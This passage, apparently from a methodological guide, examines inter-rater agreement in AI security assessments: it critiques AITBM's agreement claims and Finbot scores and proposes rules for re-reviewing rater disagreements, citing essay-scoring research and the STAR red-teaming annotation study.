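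If a panel publishes only its average grades, nobody else can calculate any of these agreement figures. Four reviewers who all give a company 2 out of 4 produce the same average as two who give 0 and two who give 4. The panel could publish the individual grades without the reviewers' names. Even then, a panel that grades eight companies has only eight units for each question, so any coefficient would have a wide confidence interval.

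### AITBM's claims about agreement

AITBM claims on its home page that vague severity language in other frameworks leads to 15–30% disagreement between assessors of the same system, and that its own rubrics produce a variance of 0.00 on a worked example. Neither claim comes with a table of ratings or a named study.

The first claim is also ambiguous. The home page calls the 15–30% "disagreement", while AITBM's analysis of gaps in other frameworks calls it "variance". For A and B, the result depends on which meaning applies:

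| Possible meaning | A and B | Compared with 15–30% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of controls with different levels | 35% | above |
| Share of the variance in single ratings that doesn't come from the controls | 27% | inside |
| Difference between the final risk scores | under 2% | below |

A range of 15–30% would be plausible as the share of paired ratings that differ. The volunteers who rated evaluation reports differed on 14.6% of their pairs, and the two assessors of 30 AI security controls differed on 40%. But the range can't be a baseline for measuring AITBM's improvement until somebody states what it measures and where it comes from.

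The second claim, also on the home page, is that independent assessors reach the same numbers every time for Finbot, a financial advice agent that serves as AITBM's test case. The page doesn't give the number of assessors or their ratings. There and on its *Resources* page, AITBM invites contributors to validate consistency between assessors. According to the *Resources* page, the full specification, including a Finbot validation, is on GitHub. The request for further tests is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that assessors already agree every time.

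The published results for Finbot also differ. The home page shows a risk score of 10.0 and a multiplier of 1.35 for combined operational risks. AITBM's *AIDEFEND Mapping*, which links the framework to a catalogue of defences, gives the same case a starting score of 9.7 and a multiplier of 1.60.

The 9.7 doesn't follow from AITBM's own formula. A multiplier of 1.60 requires all four features of the deployment to score above 0.75. If their weights add up to 1, the operational risk R is more than 0.75 × 1.60, or 1.20. The mapping gives 0.40 for confidence in the evidence (C) and 0.32 for intrinsic strength (V). The score before the cap is therefore more than

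10 × (1.20 / 0.40) × [0.15 + 0.85 × (1 − 0.32)] = 21.8,

and the cap reduces it to 10.0.

The cap also makes it easy to get a variance of zero. With the same R and C, any intrinsic strength up to 0.78 gives a final score of 10.0. One assessor's ratings could average 1.3 on the scale from 0 to 4 and another's 3.1, and both would report the same risk. Even a genuine variance of 0.00 in Finbot's final score would therefore be almost no evidence that assessors agreed on its controls.

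Finbot is also a poor test because AITBM chose the formula's floor of 0.15 so that the calculation would reproduce Finbot's known result. Testing the formula requires a system that was not used to set it. Testing the assessors requires their original ratings of each control.

AITBM's comparison of frameworks lists targets for inter-rater reliability only for AITBM. It lists none for AIVSS version 0.8 or for AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents from January 2026. The comparison is AITBM's own assessment of rival schemes, and it doesn't give a coefficient or a minimum value for AITBM's targets. Even a specific target wouldn't show how well AITBM's assessors agree.

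### Why there are so few figures

Published agreement figures are rare partly because researchers often leave them out even when several people have rated the same material. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on training AI with human feedback, most of which gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections. Those papers come from a neighbouring field, but security researchers who use human labels may do the same.

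The frameworks give assessors little reason to measure their agreement. If AITBM's comparison is right, neither AIVSS nor AIUC-1 has a reliability target. AITBM's own confidence score doesn't reward a second assessor either. It multiplies the share of controls tested by a factor for the assessor's independence (0.60 for self-assessment, 0.80 for an internal assessor and 1.00 for an external one) and another for how realistic the test environment was. A company can raise its score by replacing its own staff with an outside assessor, but not by hiring two outside assessors and comparing their ratings.

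The cost of expert time is another likely reason these figures are rare. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* required more than 200 hours of expert annotation. Jin and colleagues had about 5,800 conversations and answers to score, and their experts checked 100, or less than 2%. The model calls in Owiredu-Ashley's study cost less than 15 dollars in total. Automated scoring makes large studies affordable, but it lets researchers publish agreement between models without measuring how much human experts agree.

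Assessors sometimes resolve their disagreements before anyone measures them. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), at least two AI experts rated each work task, and additional reviews kept the standard deviation of each task's ratings at or below 1. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.539 for how far current AI could automate the task and 0.511 for how much human involvement it needed. If the researchers calculated alpha after those reviews, agreement on the first ratings was probably lower. CERT/CC's analysts discussed their differences before anyone calculated kappa. In commercial assessments, two colleagues may agree on a level before either writes one down, which would leave no separate ratings to compare.

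Repeat studies are difficult because the frameworks are new and the systems keep changing. AIVSS version 0.8 and AITBM's specification are both less than a year old. The payment protocol in *Beyond the Mandate* reached version 0.2 in April, and the researchers had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment existed. For the riskiest systems, AITBM halves the freshness of evidence after about 30 days. A second assessor working six months later may be rating a different system with a different rubric. Each system also has too few controls to estimate an agreement coefficient precisely.

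Other explanations are plausible, but the studies here offer no direct evidence for them. Most clients probably pay for one assessor, since a second adds to the bill and may produce an awkward disagreement. Reports on weaknesses in a live system are also often confidential, but that is a better reason to withhold evidence than to withhold agreement figures. A table of paired levels need not name the client or describe an attack, and Jin and colleagues published their coefficients while restricting access to dangerous prompts and answers.

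Low agreement may also go unpublished because it makes a dataset or an assessment service look unreliable. A team that gets a kappa of 0.40 can rewrite its rubric, retrain its raters and report only the second result. Jafari and colleagues had less reason to hide poor agreement because they were studying disagreement. If selective reporting is common, the published kappas above 0.80 are higher than an ordinary pair of assessors should expect.

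## When to re-review a disagreement instead of averaging it

Even two well-trained assessors will disagree on some controls, but a client usually wants one level for each. Averaging the two ratings is the quickest way to get one. It works well for small random differences but badly when one assessor rates a control 4 and the other rates it 1. A team therefore needs a rule for which differences to average and which to re-review, and it should write the rule before anyone rates a control.

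### The case for averaging

The argument for averaging rests on classical test theory. Meadows and Billington, in a review of research on exam marking, give its basic equation as

X = T + E,

where X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. The theory assumes that errors are random and normally distributed. If they are also independent between assessors and centred on zero, A's mistakes partly cancel B's. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of k ratings will be:

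r_k = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r],

where r is the reliability of one assessor's ratings. For A and B, r is 0.726, so the average of their ratings has a reliability of 1.452/1.726, or 0.84, which matches the result from splitting the variance. The standard error for one control falls from 0.63 of a level to 0.44.

Averaging is good enough for some of the seven disagreements between A and B. If A gives a control 3 and B gives it 4, then 3.5 is a fair summary, and the control passes at level 2 whichever assessor is right.

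### Where averaging fails

The ratings of 4 and 1 average to 2.5, a rating neither assessor gave. If B discovered a working attack, the control should be rated 1, but if B misread a log, the correct rating may be 4. The average is wrong in both cases, and it doesn't help an engineer work out what to repair.

A three-level gap is probably not random scatter. The differences between A and B on the other 19 controls have a standard deviation of 0.57, and three levels is more than five times that. The gap looks more like missed evidence than the small errors that averaging cancels.

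With a pass mark of 2, averaging also produces odd verdicts. Two controls each received ratings of 1 and 2, so they average 1.5 and fail. The control rated 4 and 1 averages 2.5 and passes, although one assessor found only minimal protection.

Averaging also cannot remove an error that both assessors make. The variance calculation for A and B attributed 1.05 to real differences between controls. Suppose 0.20 of that is error they share, perhaps because both trusted the same outdated test report. The reliability of their average, measured against the true state of the controls, is then 0.68, not 0.84. Even with an unlimited number of assessors who trusted that report, it would reach only 0.81, whereas the Spearman–Brown formula would predict a value close to 1.

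Adding assessors can make the average less accurate if only one of them finds an exploit. With four ratings of 4 and one of 1, the mean is 3.4. With nine ratings of 4 and one of 1, it rises to 3.7, although the exploit works just as well.

### Mean, median and lowest rating

The median is a common remedy for extreme ratings, but with two assessors it is the same as the mean. With three or more it follows the majority:

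| Ratings of one control | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 3.0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.4 | 4 | 1 |

Some sports use a similar method. In the high school diving competition that McGee and Cao analyse, the scorers drop the highest and lowest of five judges' ratings and add up the other three. All five judges watch the same dive, so an extreme rating probably reflects one judge's quirk. But in a security assessment, the assessor with the extreme rating may be the only one who tried the right attack.

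Taking the lowest rating preserves the finding of the assessor who gave it. AITBM uses a weighted mean within an axis, so strength in one sub-metric can offset weakness in another. For the freshness of evidence it uses the minimum, so fresh evidence can't make up for stale evidence. The minimum also suits two assessors' ratings if the lower one rests on an attack that worked, since a good result elsewhere doesn't cancel that attack.

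If the lower rating comes from ordinary scatter, though, the minimum is biased downward. For two assessors with independent normal errors, it falls below the true level by 0.56 standard deviations on average, which is about a third of a level for A and B. For five assessors the average shortfall is nearly three-quarters of a level, so a client who paid for more assessors would tend to get a lower score for the same system.

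In the running example, taking the lower rating for every control reduces the average level from 1.93 to 1.70. With equal weights and R equal to C, this bias raises AITBM's risk score from 5.9 to 6.4, which moves the system from the lower-risk tier to the medium one. The lowest rating is therefore more useful as a temporary level for a disputed control than as a general way to combine ratings.

### A limit for ratings and a limit for the coefficient

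A large gap between two ratings is a reason to re-review that control, while a low agreement coefficient is a reason to revise the rubric or the training. Suppose a team re-reviews any control whose ratings differ by two or more levels, and revises the rubric if linear kappa is below 0.60. A and B have a linear kappa of 0.656, so the team keeps the rubric but re-reviews the control they rated 4 and 1. C and D never differ by more than one level, so the team re-reviews none of their controls, but their linear kappa of 0.33 shows a problem with the rubric or the training.

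A satisfactory coefficient doesn't settle any individual rating. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modernizing Ground Truth* that studies of AI in education often accept ratings as "ground truth" once a single coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa, is high enough. With a threshold of 0.60, the ratings of all 20 controls in the running example would be accepted, including those for the control on which the assessors most obviously contradict each other.

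*Benchmark quality rubric* is a scheme for judging security benchmarks for AI agents. Raters score each benchmark from 0 to 3 on five criteria. One rater is enough for routine review, but any benchmark that will support a published recommendation needs two raters and adjudication. The rubric must also reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.6 in a pilot on 12 benchmarks before anyone uses it to decide which benchmarks to include in the catalogue. The pilot is pending.

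Twelve benchmarks may be too few for that test. If the kappa measures agreement on the 12 overall verdicts, which fall into three bands, a result of 0.6 would have a 95% margin of error of nearly 0.4 either way. If it measures agreement on all 60 ratings of individual criteria, the margin would be about 0.15, provided that the five ratings of each benchmark are independent.

Testing programmes also set a minimum level of agreement with experts for individual raters. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how they mix responses that experts have already scored into a rater's normal work. The programme may retrain or dismiss a rater who falls below the minimum, or rescore that rater's work. A security team could do the same with a few stored evidence files, though this would also penalise an assessor who noticed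 something the experts had missed.

A steady difference in severity needs its own limit, because reviewing C and D's controls one at a time would raise the same question 20 times. *Reliability of Essay Rating and Score Adjustment* (1993) offers a statistical alternative, a model that separates each reader's severity from their inconsistency and estimates the true scores after allowing for both. The adjustment can put a panel on a common scale, but it can't show whether a strict expert, like the one who scored dangerous answers in *FUSE*, was too strict or the only one strict enough. For C and D, dividing the gap equally gives the same levels as averaging.

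If one assessment exceeds both limits, it makes sense to repair the rubric first, since a new rubric may change the disputed ratings. The team then needs fresh controls to measure agreement again, because the assessors have discussed the old ones.

### Three rules for single ratings

With level 2 as the pass mark, three simple rules give quite different workloads for A and B:

| Send a control back if the ratings are | Controls sent back | Pairs of ratings (A, B) |
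|---|---|---|
| different at all | 7 of 20 | (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2), (3, 4), (4, 1) |
| two or more levels apart | 1 of 20 | (4, 1) |
| on opposite sides of the pass mark | 3 of 20 | (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 1) |

The two-level rule resembles one in university grading. King Khalid University (2025) appoints a third evaluator when two evaluators differ by more than 25% of the total mark, and the third evaluation is final. On a scale from 0 to 4, a difference of more than 25% is more than one level.

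For a contract with a pass mark, the two-level rule misses two of the three controls where the assessors disagree about a pass, because their ratings, (1, 2) and (2, 1), differ by only one level. The pass-mark rule flags both. It would not flag a control rated 2 and 4, because both assessors pass it, even though such a gap may mean that one of them missed something. Using both rules adds no further reviews here, since the only control flagged by the two-level rule, rated 4 and 1, is also flagged by the pass-mark rule. Reviewing every difference would add four more controls, whose verdicts could change only if both assessors were wrong.

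None of the three rules covers the 13 controls on which A and B match. *When raters disagree, then what* (2002) examined this kind of gap in the Test of Spoken English, where a third rater settles discrepancies. It used a statistical model of the ratings to check whether that procedure caught every anomalous rating, and suggests that looking for obvious disagreement is important but not enough.

Randomly checking some of the controls on which the assessors agree would help a little. If two of the 13 matching ratings are wrong and a third assessor checks three of the 13 at random, there is a 42% chance of checking at least one of the wrong ones.

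### Setting the limit from costs

Whether a control is worth reviewing depends on what would happen without the review. A review pays for itself if

chance that the unreviewed verdict is wrong × cost of that error > cost of the review.

Suppose a review takes 4 hours, a wrong pass leads to 200 hours of incident work, and a wrong fail leads to 20 hours of unnecessary repairs. A control that would otherwise pass is worth reviewing if the chance of error is above 2% (4/200). For a control that would otherwise fail, the chance has to be above 20% (4/20). With averaging as the default and invented chances of error, the seven disagreements look like this:

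| Ratings | Controls | Verdict without review | Chance that it is wrong | Expected saving per control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1 | Pass (2.5) | 50% | 100 hours |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | Fail (1.5) | 40% | 8 hours |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | Pass (2.5) | 3% | 6 hours |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | Pass (3.5) | 0.5% | 1 hour |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | Fail (0.5) | 1% | 0.2 hours |

With these figures, the team should review the five controls in the first three rows. If a wrong pass lost the team only 100 hours, reviewing a control rated 2 and 3 would save only 3 hours, less than the review takes. The team would then review only the three controls that the pass-mark rule sends back. If a wrong pass loses a great deal of time, a control may need another review even when the assessors agree. At a loss of 200 hours, a control that both assessors rated 2 is worth reviewing again if there is more than a 2% chance that both missed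 something serious.

The savings are upper limits because they assume that a review always reaches the right verdict. The chances of error are harder to estimate than the costs. A team could start by guessing these chances and replace the guesses as it records how often reviews overturn each kind of verdict.

### What essay scoring suggests about a third rating

The best evidence on how much a third rating adds comes from school essays. *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays* (Hill, 2001) used four essays from each of more than 1,500 students in Pennsylvania. Two teams of three scorers scored every essay from 1 to 4 on each of five domains. Because every essay had a third score from each team, Hill could apply any adjudication rule afterwards and check whether the two teams would have reached the same result.

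| Rule for a single essay | Extra scoring | One team passes the essay, the other fails it |
|---|---|---|
| No third scorer, total score decides | 0% | 14.0% |
| Third scorer after any difference on any domain | 79% | 13.3% |
| No third scorer, both scorers must pass the essay | 0% | 18% |
| No third scorer, one pass is enough | 0% | 14% |
| Third scorer decides if one scorer passes the essay and the other fails it | 18% | 13% |
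| Third scorer if the total is 1 to 4 points short of passing, two highest scores count | 19% | 12% |

Reviewing every difference required 79% more scoring and hardly changed the verdicts. The correlation between the teams' totals stayed at 0.85. The share of totals within two points of each other rose from 56% to 68%, mostly because the rule made nearly all totals even numbers. Rounding the unreviewed totals up to even numbers was enough to raise the share to 64%. Concentrating reviews on the pass mark gave similar results for less than a quarter of the extra work.

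When three essays counted together, the teams disagreed about only 146 to 150 of the 1,719 students (8% to 9%) under all the rules, with or without adjudication. Collecting more writing from each student therefore reduced disagreement much more than rereading the same writing. However, Hill (2002), in *New Knowledge about Writing*, estimates that each additional writing task would cost $500,000 and delay the results by ten weeks.

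The third scorer probably helped less than expected in Hill's study because scorers split mostly on borderline essays, where a third scorer is little better than a coin toss. The expected gain is larger if each scorer gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two scorers then agree on the correct verdict 64% of the time and split 32% of the time. Settling the splits by coin toss gives 80% accuracy overall, while using a third scorer gives 90%.

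Hill measured consistency between teams, not accuracy, so the adjudicated scores may have been more accurate without the comparison showing it. Essay scoring also differs from security assessment because every scorer has the complete essay, while a security review can uncover an attack that one assessor never saw. Still, the result suggests that asking a third assessor for one more level, without new evidence or reasons, may add little for borderline controls.

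Giving only some systems a second review also raises a fairness problem. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* considers a test in which only 20% of responses get a second score. One student's response receives a 0 and a 1, and a supervisor resolves the difference to 1. The company argues that such students benefit from a more robust process than students with one score. If only some of a client's systems have a second assessor, their scores may not be fully comparable with the rest.

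### From a flag to a decision

After the rule sends a control back, the person holding the sealed ratings can compare the assessors' evidence and written reasons. The reasons usually point to one of four causes, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | What the reasons look like | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The reason fits a different level from the one recorded | The assessor corrects the level, and the log keeps both |
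| Different evidence | One assessor cites a test or log that the other never saw | The assessors exchange evidence |
| Different readings of the rubric | Both cite the same fact but interpret a requirement differently | Whoever maintains the rubric clarifies it |
| Different judgement | Both accept the facts and the wording but weigh them differently | An adjudicator decides |

If the assessors had different evidence, someone should try to reproduce the finding before anyone re-rates the control. A few failed attempts don't refute the finding. If an attack works 7% of the time, it takes 42 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

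A new reading of the rubric can also affect controls on which A and B agreed, because they may both have used the wrong interpretation. Sheffield Hallam University's *Resolving Differences following Internal Module Standardisation* has a sensible rule for a similar problem. Two markers who have second-marked the whole cohort's work may agree to change individual marks, and they must document the changes. If they have second-marked only a sample, they may correct minor errors such as a wrong total, but a wider concern calls for re-marking the whole cohort.

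After the exchange, A and B each rate the control again, alone and in writing. One further round seems enough. The assessment software Chalk & Wire keeps returning disputed criteria to the assessors until their scores fall within a set limit. This guarantees a result, but it gives tired assessors a reason to move their scores closer together when the evidence hasn't changed. HelioCampus' *Understanding Inter-Rater Reliability* describes software with a clearer end point. If a third assessor's score exactly matches one of the earlier scores, that score is final. Otherwise, an adjudicator decides.

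The plan also has to specify how a third rating counts. If a third assessor gives 2 to the control that A rated 4 and B rated 1, the verdict depends on the rule:

| How the third rating counts | Final level | Passes at level 2? |
|---|---|---|
| It replaces the other two | 2 | yes |
| Average of all three | 2.33 | yes |
| Average of the two highest | 3 | yes |
| Average of the two closest | 1.5 | no |
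| Lowest of the three | 1 | no |

Johnson (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four methods that testing agencies commonly used and found that the choice of method may change the share of essays that pass. Some methods may also artificially inflate reliability. For example, a rule that discards whichever rating is furthest from the others will make the remaining ratings agree more closely.

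Some disputes will remain after these steps. The report should then record the split, for example "A: 4, B: 1, adjudicator: 2, unresolved", and say what evidence would settle it. The lowest rating with a sound reason can serve as the temporary level for a pass mark. The report should give the final score as a range. For example, if every other control has the average rating, the weights are equal and R equals C, AITBM's risk score is 5.75 when the disputed control is rated 4 and 6.07 when it is rated 1. The difference is small, but it crosses the tier boundary at 6.0, so the client needs to know about it.

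### STAR's arbitrators

Some red teaming, in which people try to provoke an AI system into harmful behaviour, already uses written reasons to arbitrate disagreements. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people attacked a language model in 8,360 conversations. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. If the ratings were two or more steps apart, a third annotator read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating with reasons. The dataset keeps all three ratings.

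In most cases the arbitrators agreed partly with each annotator, and they often identified the word that had caused the dispute. Recurring questions included whether a fictional story containing a stereotype "promotes" that stereotype, and whether the model is at fault if the attacker tricked it into a harmful answer. Notes like these are useful for revising a rubric, and averaging the scores would not produce them.

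The trigger has the same weakness as the two-level rule for A and B. "Probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are one step apart, so two annotators could disagree about the verdict without the case going to arbitration. Such disagreements were probably common, because Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when Weidinger and colleagues reduced it to broken or not broken. *STAR* doesn't report how many cases went to arbitration or test whether arbitration made the labels more accurate, so it shows that the procedure is feasible on a large scale but not how much it improves the ratings.

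Weidinger and colleagues also matched annotators and arbitrators to the subject. Medical professionals rated medical conversations, and members of a demographic group normally rated attacks on that group. In a hate speech comparison, group members judged that the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, against 41% for other annotators. A majority from outside the group could have outvoted members who recognised an indirect insult. The adjudicator for a security control also needs expertise in the disputed matter, because a general auditor may not see why an attack on an agent's identity tokens is serious.

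### Discussion, conformity and seniority

Discussion is popular where resources are limited because, unlike adjudication, it doesn't require a third rater (Trace, Janssen and Meier, 2017, *Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment*). It can also improve later ratings. In *A Study of Raters’ Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance*, Ahmadi found that discussion helped five raters of spoken English understand and apply the criteria better, and rate faster and more confidently. But more confident raters aren't necessarily more accurate, and Ahmadi reports that earlier research found mixed results for discussion as a way to settle differences.

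The strongest reason for assessors to discuss a security control is that one may have evidence the other lacks. If B shows A the log of a successful attack, A has a good reason to move from 4 to 1. But A could also move because B is senior, argues more forcefully or wants to finish quickly, and the final levels would be the same. Lindhardsen (2020), in *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment*, studied recordings of raters' discussions to find out how equally they took part, which an agreed score doesn't show.

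Deference can cancel the benefit of a second assessor. If B always defers to A, the final ratings are A's, with a reliability of 0.73 instead of the 0.84 from averaging. In the disputed case, the final rating would leave out B's finding.

A few precautions limit the pressure to conform while keeping most of the value of discussion. The assessors can exchange evidence in writing before they meet, and the junior assessor can speak first. Afterwards, each re-rates the control alone and has to cite evidence or a rubric requirement for any change. An adjudicator can read both assessors' reasons with names and job titles removed. *STAR* similarly assured arbitrators that the annotators would never learn their decision.

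The log of changes can show whether an assessor repeatedly defers to others. If the same person gives way in all seven disputes, the pattern is worth investigating, though that person may simply have made more mistakes.

### Agreement before and after review

Any review changes the agreement statistics. If A sees B's evidence and moves from 4 to 1, the coefficients rise as follows:

| | Before review | After A's change |
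|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 65% | 70% |
| Linear kappa | 0.656 | 0.762 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.726 | 0.883 |

The re-review probably improved the final ratings, but it didn't make A and B more consistent when they rate independently. If they settled all seven differences, every kappa would be 1, even if the rubric were poor. A new client who hires only one of them should therefore look at the figures from before the re-review, which indicate how much a second assessor's independent ratings would differ.

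The security score can use the reviewed levels if the report states how many controls were re-reviewed, which rule triggered the re-review and how many levels changed. Any coefficient calculated after discussion, as in the SSVC pilot, should be labelled as post-discussion.
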